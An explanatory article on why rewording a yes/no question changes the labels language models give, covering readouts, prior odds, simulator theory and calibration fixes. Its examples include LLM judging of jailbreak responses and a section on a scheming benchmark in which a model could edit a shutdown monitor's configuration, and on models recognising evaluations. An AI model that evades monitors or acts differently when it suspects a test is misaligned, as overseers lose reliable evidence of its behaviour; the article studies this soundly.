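# Do language models classify, or write what an answer usually looks like? Why the wording of a question changes the label

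## How a language model turns a question into a label

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many organisations now also use these models to classify material, for example to decide whether a comment is toxic, a student's answer is correct, or another model's reply breaks a safety rule. The usual method is to put the material into a prompt, ask a yes/no question about it and record the answer as a label. The label often changes when the question is reworded, even if both versions are about the same fact. Question-framing bias is a systematic change in the label a model gives the same material, caused by wording that should not matter.

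In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to judge jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game that glorifies war and violence against civilians. Asked whether the response provided actionable, concrete guidance toward making such a game, GPT-5 wrote "Yes" and cited the realistic missions, the weapons and the morally ambiguous protagonist. Asked whether the same response avoided such guidance, it wrote "Yes" again, stating that the description was high-level and gave no concrete steps.

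A reversed pair is two questions about the same material whose correct answers are opposite, such as "Is it toxic?" and "Is it non-toxic?" The answer word is the token that expresses the answer, such as "Yes", and the verdict is what that answer means for the material. In the video game example, the answer word was "Yes" both times, so the verdict changed from "this is usable guidance" to "this is not". A model can also fail by answering "No" to both questions. GPT-5 did this for a plan to steal from a charity, first because the response was too vague and then because it described a specific tactic.

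A developer who counts successful jailbreaks scores the video game response as a success with the first question and as a failure with the second, and won't notice the problem if they ask only one. Huang (2026) writes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a model that answers "yes" to both has "no readable verdict in any single question". In a moderation system, a comment may stay up or come down depending on which template an engineer wrote. The error is harder to notice in annotation, and if the wording biases labels in one direction, labelling a hundred thousand more comments with the same wording does not average the bias out. Hwang and colleagues tested fourteen models and found that contradictory pairs made up between 5.69% (GPT-5-mini) and 66.29% (a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024) of the total.

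Writing a fair reversed pair of questions takes care. "Is it not correct that...?" looks like the reverse of "Is it correct that...?", but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that it can sound as though the asker expects a "yes". The benchmark therefore includes the more symmetrical "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?". People also disagree about what "yes" means after a negative question. An English speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no".

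### From the prompt to the answer word

Hwang and colleagues' toxicity prompt has a line that casts the model as a careful toxicity detector, followed by the question, an instruction to think step by step, a format for the answer and the text to label. Software joins these parts into one string and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question and the text to label therefore enter the network as parts of the same sequence. Ordinary language models have no separate input for the text to label.

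The network then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}.$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has many thousands of entries, and "Yes" and "No" are only two of them. Someone still has to choose a readout, which is a rule for turning the probabilities into a label. Four readouts are in common use.

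One is to look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no", ignore everything else and take the larger. Jurafsky and Martin do this for sentiment, comparing "positive" with "negative" after a prompt about the sentence "I like Jackie Chan". The natural measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The sum in the softmax cancels, so the log-odds are simply a difference between two logits:

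$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)} = u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}.$$

The label is "yes" if the result is above zero and "no" if it is below. The comparison also measures how much more probable one answer is than the other, which makes it useful in experiments. But a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing, a weakness that *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) identified early. Suppose that after "Is this comment toxic?" a model gives 0.30 to "No", 0.22 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "Toxic", with the rest scattered. The comparison returns "No", although the two words that mean the comment is toxic have a combined probability of 0.42. The paper's remedy was to list the permitted answers in the prompt, so that less probability goes to other words.

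Greedy decoding picks the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. It gives the same result as comparing only "yes" and "no" whenever one of them is the most likely token, but the most likely token may be neither. If the reply starts with "The" or "I", the model has to generate more text before a reader can tell which answer it gives.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. With the invented numbers above, "No" would come out about 30 times in 100. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$, and falls to 0.27 at $\tau = 10$. Temperature rescales the log-odds without changing their sign, so it cannot turn a preference for "yes" into a preference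 for "no". Two sampled answers to the same prompt may still differ by chance, and a study of wording has to rule that out. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts and found a disagreement rate of 0.8%, well below the 5.69% they got by reversing the question.

The last readout lets the model write out reasoning before it commits. Every token it writes joins the context for the next one, so the answer word now depends on the prompt and on the rationale $r$ that the model happened to produce:

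$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{yes} \mid x, r).$$

The wording of the question can therefore change which rationale appears, and it can also change the answer that follows a given rationale. GPT-5 wrote a one-sentence rationale before each of its two "Yes" answers, and the rationales contradicted each other. Hwang and colleagues read them as after-the-fact justifications. That may be right, but the visible text is not enough to confirm it, because the rationale comes before the answer and GPT-5 also reasons before it writes either one.

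The choice of readout can change the label by itself. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented older chat models' written answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored nearly the same either way (53.2% and 53.6%). Current models show a related gap. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected replies from eight of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, and read each reply twice, once by its opening yes or no and once by its whole sentence. For plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" the two readings disagreed in 3.3% of cases, some of which were errors by the model that read the sentences. For "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" they disagreed in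 31.3%, in many cases because a fixed rule for what "yes" means had misread the reply.

### A classifier with one output per class

Before prompting took over, the normal way to label text was to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Such systems are still in wide use, and moderation offers a neat comparison because developers have built the same kind of product both ways. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe a generative version that reads instructions and writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" as text, and a streaming version with added classification heads, small output layers whose only possible outputs are the classes. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report from the company Astroware AI, made the same switch between two generations of a safety filter. Their newer model removes the part of the network that predicts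 words and puts in its place a layer with two outputs:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is a list of 1,024 numbers, the network's internal state after reading the text so far, and $W$ has one row for "safe" and one for "unsafe".

This design uses no answer words, so no probability can go to a third word, and a bias toward one word cannot affect the label. The wording of the question also stays fixed, because the same instructions precede the text in training and in use.

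The difference is smaller in the arithmetic than it looks, though. A language model's own last layer is also a matrix applied to $h$, with one row per vocabulary token instead of one per class. Comparing "yes" with "no" amounts to using two of those rows and discarding the others, which is a two-class classifier on the same internal state. What separates the systems is how the rows got their values. Training fitted the two rows of HaloGuard 2.0 to labels of safe and unsafe responses. It fitted the "yes" and "no" rows of a general model to every place in its training text where "yes" or "no" might come next. (A generative guard such as Qwen3Guard falls in between, since its developers trained it further to write particular labels after a particular prompt.)

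A dedicated output does not guarantee that the system reads the material either. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their filter on matched pairs, in which the same user request had one safe response and one unsafe response. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In the training data, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well in training by judging only the request. Its two outputs mostly reflected the request instead of the response.

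### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads enormous amounts of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log P(w)$, where $w$ is the token that came next. The model can keep this penalty low only by giving high probability to what people actually wrote. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. It can still answer questions because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training text contains so many questions followed by answers that an answer is a high-probability continuation of a question.

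Instruction tuning keeps the same penalty but trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Some of these are labelling tasks, such as naming the sentiment of a sentence. The model scores well by matching the response in the data set, so if the labels there are correct, training pushes it toward correct labels. Training also teaches it the style and format of a typical reply. The resulting instruction-tuned model is the kind people use in a chat window.

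Reinforcement learning rewards whole responses. In preference alignment, people or another model compare two responses to the same instruction, and training makes the one they prefer more likely and the other less likely. Some methods do this without reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics or logic puzzles, and rewards responses that reach the solution.

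None of these objectives, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them, compares a model's answers to two wordings of one question. A model that always gave the correct label would also be consistent. But where the model is unsure, or where the training data held few similar questions, these objectives don't reward consistency itself.

### Senses of "classification"

Whether a language model "really classifies" depends on what the word means. In one sense, every text generator does, because comparing its probabilities for "toxic" and "non-toxic" gives a label for any input, even a blank page. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) removed the correct label from the list of options and found that the models of the time still tended to pick one of the wrong ones. A label alone is therefore no evidence of how the model produced it, and the dispute is about two stricter senses of the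 word.

In the behavioural sense, which concerns inputs and outputs, a model classifies if its verdict depends on the material and not on irrelevant wording. A system can meet either requirement without the other. A program that called every comment toxic, however one asked, would be stable under rewording but would fail because the material made no difference. GPT-5 had the opposite problem with the video game, where its verdict changed with irrelevant wording. Both requirements come in degrees, so it makes more sense to ask how far a model classifies, and on which material, than to expect a yes or no. Deciding which wording is irrelevant also takes judgment, since "toxic" and "rude" are different properties and a model should distinguish between them.

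In the mechanistic sense, a model classifies if some internal variable tracks the property in question and drives the answer. Researchers usually test for tracking with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property from the model's internal activations. Jurafsky and Martin report that such studies have found grammatical structure and meaning represented inside language models. But a variable that a probe can read may play no part in producing the answer. To show that the variable drives the answer, an experimenter has to change it and see the answer change.

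A model could pass the mechanistic test and fail the behavioural one if its answer depended on both an internal variable for toxicity and a strong bias toward the word "yes". It could also give consistent, mostly correct answers by tracking something that usually accompanies toxicity, such as swear words.

### Three explanations of the same two answers

On the typical-answer view, the model writes what usually follows such a question, and the material only partly affects the answer. GPT-5 wrote "Yes" twice because a typical answer to each question is "Yes" with a plausible reason.

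On the distorted-report view, the model judges the material, but the answer word, label or position shifts what it reports. If so, GPT-5 had one verdict on the video game response, and one of its two "Yes" answers did not match it.

On the question-as-evidence view, the model infers something about the material, or about what the asker wants, from being asked the question. Asking whether the response avoided giving guidance suggests that it may well have, or that the asker hopes it did, and GPT-5 answered accordingly.

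## The view that the model writes what an answer usually looks like

The case for the typical-answer view starts from how people ask questions. Someone who posts code on a forum and asks "Is there a bug here?" has usually just watched the program fail, so a regular reader could guess "yes" without looking at the code. A model that learned from many such exchanges could make the same guess. Written out as premises, the argument is:

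1. Training rewards a model for predicting text, including the text that follows questions.
2. People ask "Is there a bug here?" mostly when there is one, so "yes" is more common among written answers to that question than bugs are among pieces of code in general.
3. A model that predicts well picks up this pattern, so the question alone makes "yes" likelier, before the code has had any influence.

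If the code gives the model little information, the model writes the usual answer. A reworded question may have a different usual answer, so the label can change even though the code is the same. The third premise more or less follows from the other two, so the view depends on whether those two hold for current models and on how large the effect is.

### Prior odds and the weight of the material

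The prior odds of an answer are the odds of "yes" given the question alone. Write $q$ for the question and $m$ for the material. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information, gives

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, m) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)\, P(m \mid q, \text{yes})}{P(m \mid q)},$$

and the same holds with "no" in place of "yes". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(m \mid q)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

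$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q, m)}{P(\text{no} \mid q, m)} = \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{no} \mid q)} + \log \frac{P(m \mid q, \text{yes})}{P(m \mid q, \text{no})}.$$

The log-odds of "yes" are the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the material. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the material when the answer is "yes" divided by its probability when the answer is "no". Neutral material has a ratio of 1, and the log of 1 is 0, so it doesn't change the log-odds.

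Any consistent set of probabilities obeys this formula, so the formula can't show that a model works this way. The typical-answer view also claims that the first term reflects how often people answer that particular question with "yes", and that the term is large enough to matter.

Suppose someone shows a model a conversation and wants to know whether it is a test or comes from a real user. Let the prior odds of "yes" be 4:1 for "Is this a test?" and 7:3 for "Is this a real user?" (the numbers are invented). If the model reads the conversation as favouring "test" by the same ratio $r$ under both questions, the odds of "yes" are $4r$ for the first question and $\frac{7}{3r}$ for the second.

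| Material | P("yes") to "Is this a test?" | P("yes") to "Is this a real user?" | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "real user" 20:1 | 0.17 | 0.98 | Real user, both times |
| Favours "real user" 3:1 | 0.57 | 0.88 | Contradictory |
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.70 | Contradictory |
| Favours "test" 3:1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | Test, both times |
| Favours "test" 20:1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Test, both times |

The model answers "yes" to both questions whenever $r$ lies between 1/4 and 7/3. Contradictions therefore occur mostly when the material is ambiguous. The range is lopsided because "Is this a test?" has the stronger prior, so 3:1 evidence for a real user still produces a contradiction, but 3:1 evidence for a test does not. If the two prior odds multiplied to less than 1, the model would instead answer "no" to both questions over some range of $r$. GPT-5's two "No" answers about the plan to steal from a charity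 would require such priors.

The two log-odds in a row of the table add up to $\log(4 \times 7/3) \approx 2.23$ for all material, where a consistent classifier would give zero. The inconsistency only seems to fade in the table because the two probabilities add up to 1.50 for neutral material and to 1.09 at 20:1 for "test". An experimenter with access to token probabilities can look for the constant sum of log-odds. Finding it would not prove the typical-answer view, since a fixed preference for the word "yes" would also produce it. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking whether the constant varies with the frequency of answers to each question.

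"Ambiguous" here means ambiguous to the model. A weak model may get a ratio close to 1 on material that any person would find clear. Hwang and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model contradicted itself far more often than GPT-5-mini. That would fit this view, but it would also fit any theory in which better models read better.

Two "yes" answers about neutral material can also be good predictions. If people in the training text answered "yes" to 80% of the "Is this a test?" questions and 70% of the "Is this a real user?" questions, then 0.80 and 0.70 are the right probabilities, because the two questions came up in different conversations. The answers contradict each other only when someone asks both questions about the same material, and a model can predict its training text perfectly even if that never happens in the text.

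### Simulated speakers

The first premise rests on a wider theory, set out by a writer using the name Janus in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. In this theory, a language model is a simulator that continues a text as the people in it would, and any beliefs or aims belong to the simulated characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) took up the idea and described a chat system built on a base model as "role-play all the way down". On this view, a system playing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France because that is the best way to stay in character. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as champions, as a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have done.

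Their most useful example for yes/no questions is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers accordingly. The model, they argue, picks nothing. It produces each answer so that it fits the earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names some object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object, which fits just as well. (They add that the model could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden monologue, which a current reasoning model has room to do.)

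The model might produce a verdict on a comment in the same way. Nothing settles the verdict before the question arrives, and when the two halves of a reversed pair go into separate conversations, the first answer can't constrain the second. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that invented answers vary widely when regenerated, while answers based on stored information vary little. In work on question-framing bias, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini rarely changed its answer when they repeated an identical prompt. But strong prior odds would also produce the same answer every time, so stability under repetition doesn't establish that the answer reflects a judgment.

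Several writers have restated the theory for modern assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mainly interact with. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including nostalgebraist (2025) in *the void*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which treats the theory as a hypothesis, explains why training on prediction might teach a model to simulate characters. A speaker's traits and values persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Experiments give the theory some support. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on those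 characters' traits.

The simulator theory does not imply the typical-answer view, though the two are easily confused. A simulated speaker can be competent. An experienced programmer's answer to a colleague who asks "Is there a bug here?" depends on the code, so a model that simulates the programmer well has to take the code into account. The simulator theory supports the typical-answer view only for speakers whose answers depend more on the question than on the material.

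### What it takes to predict an answer

The main objection to the typical-answer view is that saying a model "only predicts text" describes what training rewards but does not specify what the model computes in order to predict. Marks and colleagues use the example of "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. A model that knows only what answers to multiplication questions usually look like could predict a number with four or five digits, but it needs some procedure for multiplying to give high probability to 9,716. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects on similar grounds to describing a language model as a "pattern matcher", since the phrase does not specify what the matching involves.

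The objection is right that prediction can require judgment, but how much it rewards judgment varies with the question. Take the invented prior odds of 4:1 again. A model that ignores the material and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 incurs an average penalty per answer of

$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

A model that reads the material perfectly incurs no loss, so reading can reduce the loss by at most 0.50. At prior odds of 19:1, the maximum reduction is 0.20. For the multiplication question, where thousands of answers are about equally likely beforehand, it is roughly the logarithm of the number of answers, or 9.1 for 9,000 answers. Pretraining therefore puts the least pressure on a model to examine the material when the question alone makes one answer very likely.

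The model may learn even more than that, because it can acquire a skill from one kind of text and use it on another. Being able to spot bugs also helps a model predict corrected code, review comments and explanations of why a program crashed. The model may or may not use that skill when someone asks a yes/no question. The typical-answer view requires that it use the skill only partly, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that.

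### What later training changes

As stated, the first premise describes a base model, and hardly anyone labels data with a base model now. Instruction tuning can shift the prior odds. If the tuning examples contain as many "no" as "yes" answers to "Is there a bug here?", the odds for that question should move toward 1:1. If the examples contain mostly broken code, the odds still favor "yes", by as much as before or more.

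Reinforcement learning on correct answers weakens the premise more, because a usual but wrong answer gets no reward. A model that can find the bug scores higher than one that guesses from the question. Prior odds still matter when the material leaves the model unsure, since the best guess is then whichever answer is more often correct in the training tasks. The odds now come from the mix of those tasks rather than from the habits of people on the web.

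Whether that removes contradictions depends on which questions the tasks include. Suppose they include both "Is this a test?" and "Is this a real user?" about the same conversations, 60% of which are tests. The correct answer is "yes" 60% of the time for the first question and 40% of the time for the second. The prior odds are then 3:2 and 2:3, which multiply to 1, so the range in which the model contradicts itself disappears. If the tasks include only the first question, the reward does not directly affect answers to the second, and what the model learns may not generalize to it.

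Researchers disagree about how much later training changes this picture. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and called the effect of fine-tuning on it "unclear". Marks and colleagues hold that the picture still broadly applies, and note that tools for reading a base model's internal features usually work on the tuned version too. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from both base and instruction-tuned models, although tuning had rearranged how the models encoded it.

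Those findings are about what a model represents, but its prior odds of "yes" could change a great deal without any new representation, so the findings do little to support the first premise in its original form. A safer premise is that training rewards answers that match its targets, and the question still carries information about what the target is likely to be.

### Which answer is the usual one

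The second premise is a claim about human behaviour, and the bug example makes it look stronger than it is. People do tend to ask about problems they already suspect, but they also ask "Is this normal?" when they fear it isn't, and a teacher may ask "Is this correct?" about a mistake. The usual answer can as easily be "no", so it has to be found for each question separately. Counting answer words would miss many answers, because written answers often skip the "yes" and go straight to the problem, such as a missing bracket.

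In a reasoning trace that OpenAI published, a model considers a question about a text: "Is this part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior?" It writes that it can't know for sure, then settles on "no", which it calls "the general safe answer" and later "the normative answer". This is close to what the typical-answer view predicts, which is that a model looks for the answer usually given to such a question. But the model also argues that a typical user's message gives no reason to assume oversight, so it is at least partly reasoning about how common oversight is.

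Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" In its reasoning, the model checked the sum and wrote that it was correct. But it began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias toward "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model fails to reconcile predicting a knowledgeable Assistant with predicting one who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

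That is a typical-answer explanation, but the formula doesn't fit this case well. A tilt against "yes" is plausible, because adults seldom ask whether 3 + 5 is 8 without some ulterior purpose, but the material is so clear that the prior odds against "yes" would have to be enormous to outweigh it. The model had also already written the right verdict in its reasoning, which makes an error between the verdict and the answer word more plausible.

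### The grader that called scenarios tests

In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic*, Ivanov and dan_moken (2025) studied a benchmark for scheming, where an AI model works against its overseers to pursue another goal. In a typical scenario, the model learns from a company memo that management wants something other than its assigned goal. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it doesn't comply, and that it can edit the monitoring system's configuration file. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave differently from how it would in real use, which would spoil the result.

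To measure how realistic the scenarios looked, Ivanov and dan_moken asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to judge whether each was a real-world case or an evaluation and to give the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was an evaluation. The benchmark scenarios scored between 0.90 and 0.98, while a varied set of the researchers' own real prompts scored mostly between 0.1 and 0.35. Repeatedly rewriting the scenarios based on the model's stated reasons did not change the scores. Combining longer prompts, an extra change of goal, softer dilemmas and a more casual style lowered them only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

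A commenter under the post objected that the question might be producing the answer. People almost never ask a model whether it is in an evaluation, so being asked is strong evidence that it is in one, and the grader's reasons could be justifications after the fact. Someone replied by quoting the low numbers for real prompts. The next reply was that many real prompts may be easy to recognise as real because they would be useless as tests.

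A later comment, apparently by the same objector, gives a revised view that closely matches the formula. On this view, asking whether a prompt is real or an evaluation moves the prior from "almost certainly not an evaluation" to something like 1:1, and suspicious elements such as an ethical dilemma then shift the answer.

The numbers in the post allow a rough check of this view. The grader faced the same kind of question about both sets of prompts, so the prior odds are the same and cancel in a comparison. The lowest probability for the benchmark scenarios was 0.90, or odds of 9:1, and the highest for the real prompts was 0.35, or odds of about 0.54:1. The odds for the benchmark scenarios were therefore at least about 17 times higher. A grader that merely wrote the usual answer to the question could not produce that difference, so an extreme typical-answer view, on which the material hardly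 counts, fails for this model and this question. The factor of 17 is only a rough guide, because the grader stated its probabilities in words, and another commenter had seen recent Claude models jump between high and low values with little in between.

The material made a difference, but the grader may have been responding to one feature of it. Another commenter suggested that models label any high-stakes situation or serious moral dilemma an evaluation, which would be a fairly accurate rule at present. A reply, apparently from the post's author, said this fitted the results, because the grader's output mentioned a moral dilemma for essentially every benchmark scenario, and the grader stopped labelling a scenario an evaluation when the rewriting no longer had to preserve the conflict. A later comment by Ivanov also gives some support to the suspicion about the grader's reasons. He wrote that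 when models are asked a second time why a prompt looks like an evaluation, their answers list completely different signs, though he had not tested this thoroughly.

It is still unknown how much the question tilted the grader's answers, because the comparison isolates the effect of the material by cancelling out the prior odds. Ivanov and dan_moken tried several versions of the grader's prompt and noticed no effect. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, which used a similar method, reported that answers were "quite sensitive to wording" and used 162 different questions. The objector would have preferred to see a model raise the possibility of an evaluation without being asked. In the same comment, the objector also suggested appending a statement that the scenario is a simulation and measuring the probability the model assigns to those words.

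## The view that the model judges and the answer format distorts the report

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct and then opened its reply with "No". On the distorted-report view, many contradictory labels arise this way. The model reaches a sound verdict but makes an error when it has to express it as one token.

A model can use its whole network to read a comment, but a yes/no question leaves it a single word for the result, and that word has properties of its own. "Yes" may be a common way to open any reply, or there may be five other ways to say the same thing. Neither fact has anything to do with the comment. Let $j$ be the log-odds the model would give to "toxic" if nothing distorted its report, and let $b$ be a fixed preference for "yes" over "no". The log-odds of "yes" are then

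$$L_{\text{toxic?}} = j + b, \qquad L_{\text{non-toxic?}} = -j + b.$$

With $j = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, these come to 2.5 and 0.5, so the model answers "yes" to both questions even though it leans toward "toxic" both times. Half the difference between the two numbers is 1, which is $j$. If the preference is the same for both questions, asking both recovers a judgment that a single answer may not reveal.

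Some of the best current evidence for this view comes from reading one model's answers in two ways. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) took 160 items with three possible labels each and asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, whether it was true that the label was X and whether it was true that the label was not X, which made 480 reversed pairs. One readout compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. For the other, the model wrote down its probabilities for "yes" and "no". By first token, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. By stated probability, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. The material and the questions were the same, so the format must account for the shift from mostly double "no" to mostly double "yes". *Beyond Calibration* concludes that the incoherence is "partly a property of the readout".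 It says "partly" because 57 contradictory pairs remained under stated probability, the better readout, and there is no special reason to take either readout as what the model really judges.

### Several strings for one concept

The older evidence concerns models that only continued text. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. The models answered by giving each option a probability as the continuation of the question. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that understands the question may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" means nearly the same thing but is a rare phrase, so it gets very little. Surface form competition is this splitting of probability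 between different strings for the same concept.

Their remedy is to ask how much more likely the question makes each option. They divide the option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same domain:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral domain prompt})}.$$

For this data set the neutral prompt was "? the answer is:". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

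| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Puddle | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| Coffee cup | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 2.5 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 200 |

"Cup" has the highest plain probability, but "Whirlpool bath" has the highest corrected score. On the full data set, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61.0% to 66.7%. On a set of elementary science questions, it raised its accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

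Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition by reversing the prompt. They scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of "It was 3am so", rather than "it was 3am" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same for every option. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of a correct answer from about −16 to −20. In the reversed direction, both versions scored about −12.

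Holtzman and colleagues take this as a sign that competition is the main reason plain probabilities do badly. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly. Plain probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, worse for three and the same for one. With plain probability, the largest GPT-3 scored 85.2% on the originals and 83.6% on the reversed questions. With the correction, it scored 89.2% on the originals. They attribute the lower score on the reversed questions to less natural phrasing. That may be right, but it is still unclear how much of the correction's benefit came from undoing competition.

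*GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) used the same reversal to build a classifier. It compared how likely a review was after "This is amazing." and after "This is terrible.", so the model did not have to produce an answer word. On film reviews, the base model GPT-J scored 69.5 out of 100 when it predicted the description from the review, and 80.0 when it predicted the review from the description. Mentioning the source of the text and using several paraphrases of each description raised the score to 91.7. The model's weights never changed, so it evidently had information about the reviews that the usual readout failed to extract. We would expect this if the distorted-report view were right, at least for models of that generation.

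The corrected score failed on some tasks, including yes/no questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, it lowered the accuracy of a small GPT-3 from 58.5% to 53.5%, while a method that ignored both passage and question scored 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which case there was no judgment for the correction to recover.

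### Dividing out the answer to a blank

Contextual calibration, which *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced, is a close relative that suits fixed labels better. It works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt as it is, but put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the material would go.
2. Read the probability of each permitted label. If there are several content-free inputs, average the results.
3. For real material, divide each label's probability by its value from step 2.
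4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and take the largest.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30 when the comment is "N/A", and gives them 0.60 and 0.40 for a real comment. Dividing the real comment's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes from "yes" to "no". "Yes" was less likely with the real comment than with "N/A", and the correction treats that difference as the model's judgment of the comment.

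The gains on GPT-3 were large. Without any worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on sorting news articles by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four examples it rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different choices of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points.

The correction assumes that a blank input is neutral, but it may not be. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model labels whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model tends to choose the label meaning that one follows from the other. Dividing by that result adds a new bias.

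Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found a more extreme failure in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*. They had several systems route invented support tickets by a written rule, and used an empty ticket as the blank. The correction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024, from 78.9% to 86.3%. It lowered the accuracy of VON, a small system that returns decisions without writing text, from 85.2% to exactly 50%, the score for always giving the same answer on this balanced test. They explain that the rule was still in the request when the ticket was empty, so the correction removed "the signal rather than a bias". It may also matter that an empty ticket contains no refund request, so a system that reads well should lean toward "no" when asked whether the customer wants a refund.

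Both corrections date from the GPT-3 era and carry over poorly to models that reason before answering. Running a prompt on blank input doesn't measure how the wording affects a model's reasoning about a real comment.

### Correcting "yes" and "no"

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) applied the idea to yes/no questions in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. They tested sixteen open models, all released before 2025, on two data sets. One contains general-knowledge questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" In the other, each question follows a sentence of context. For example, the context is that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and the question is whether Chao is helping Yan. Half the correct answers in each set are "yes", so Bhatt and Ivanova could measure bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions.

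They compared two corrections. The Generic correction subtracts the log-probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no" after seeing only the token that opens a text. The Specific correction averages the gap between the two log-probabilities over 80% of the questions and subtracts that average from the gap on each of the other 20%, rotating until every question has been corrected. It doesn't use the correct answer to any individual question, but it relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes".

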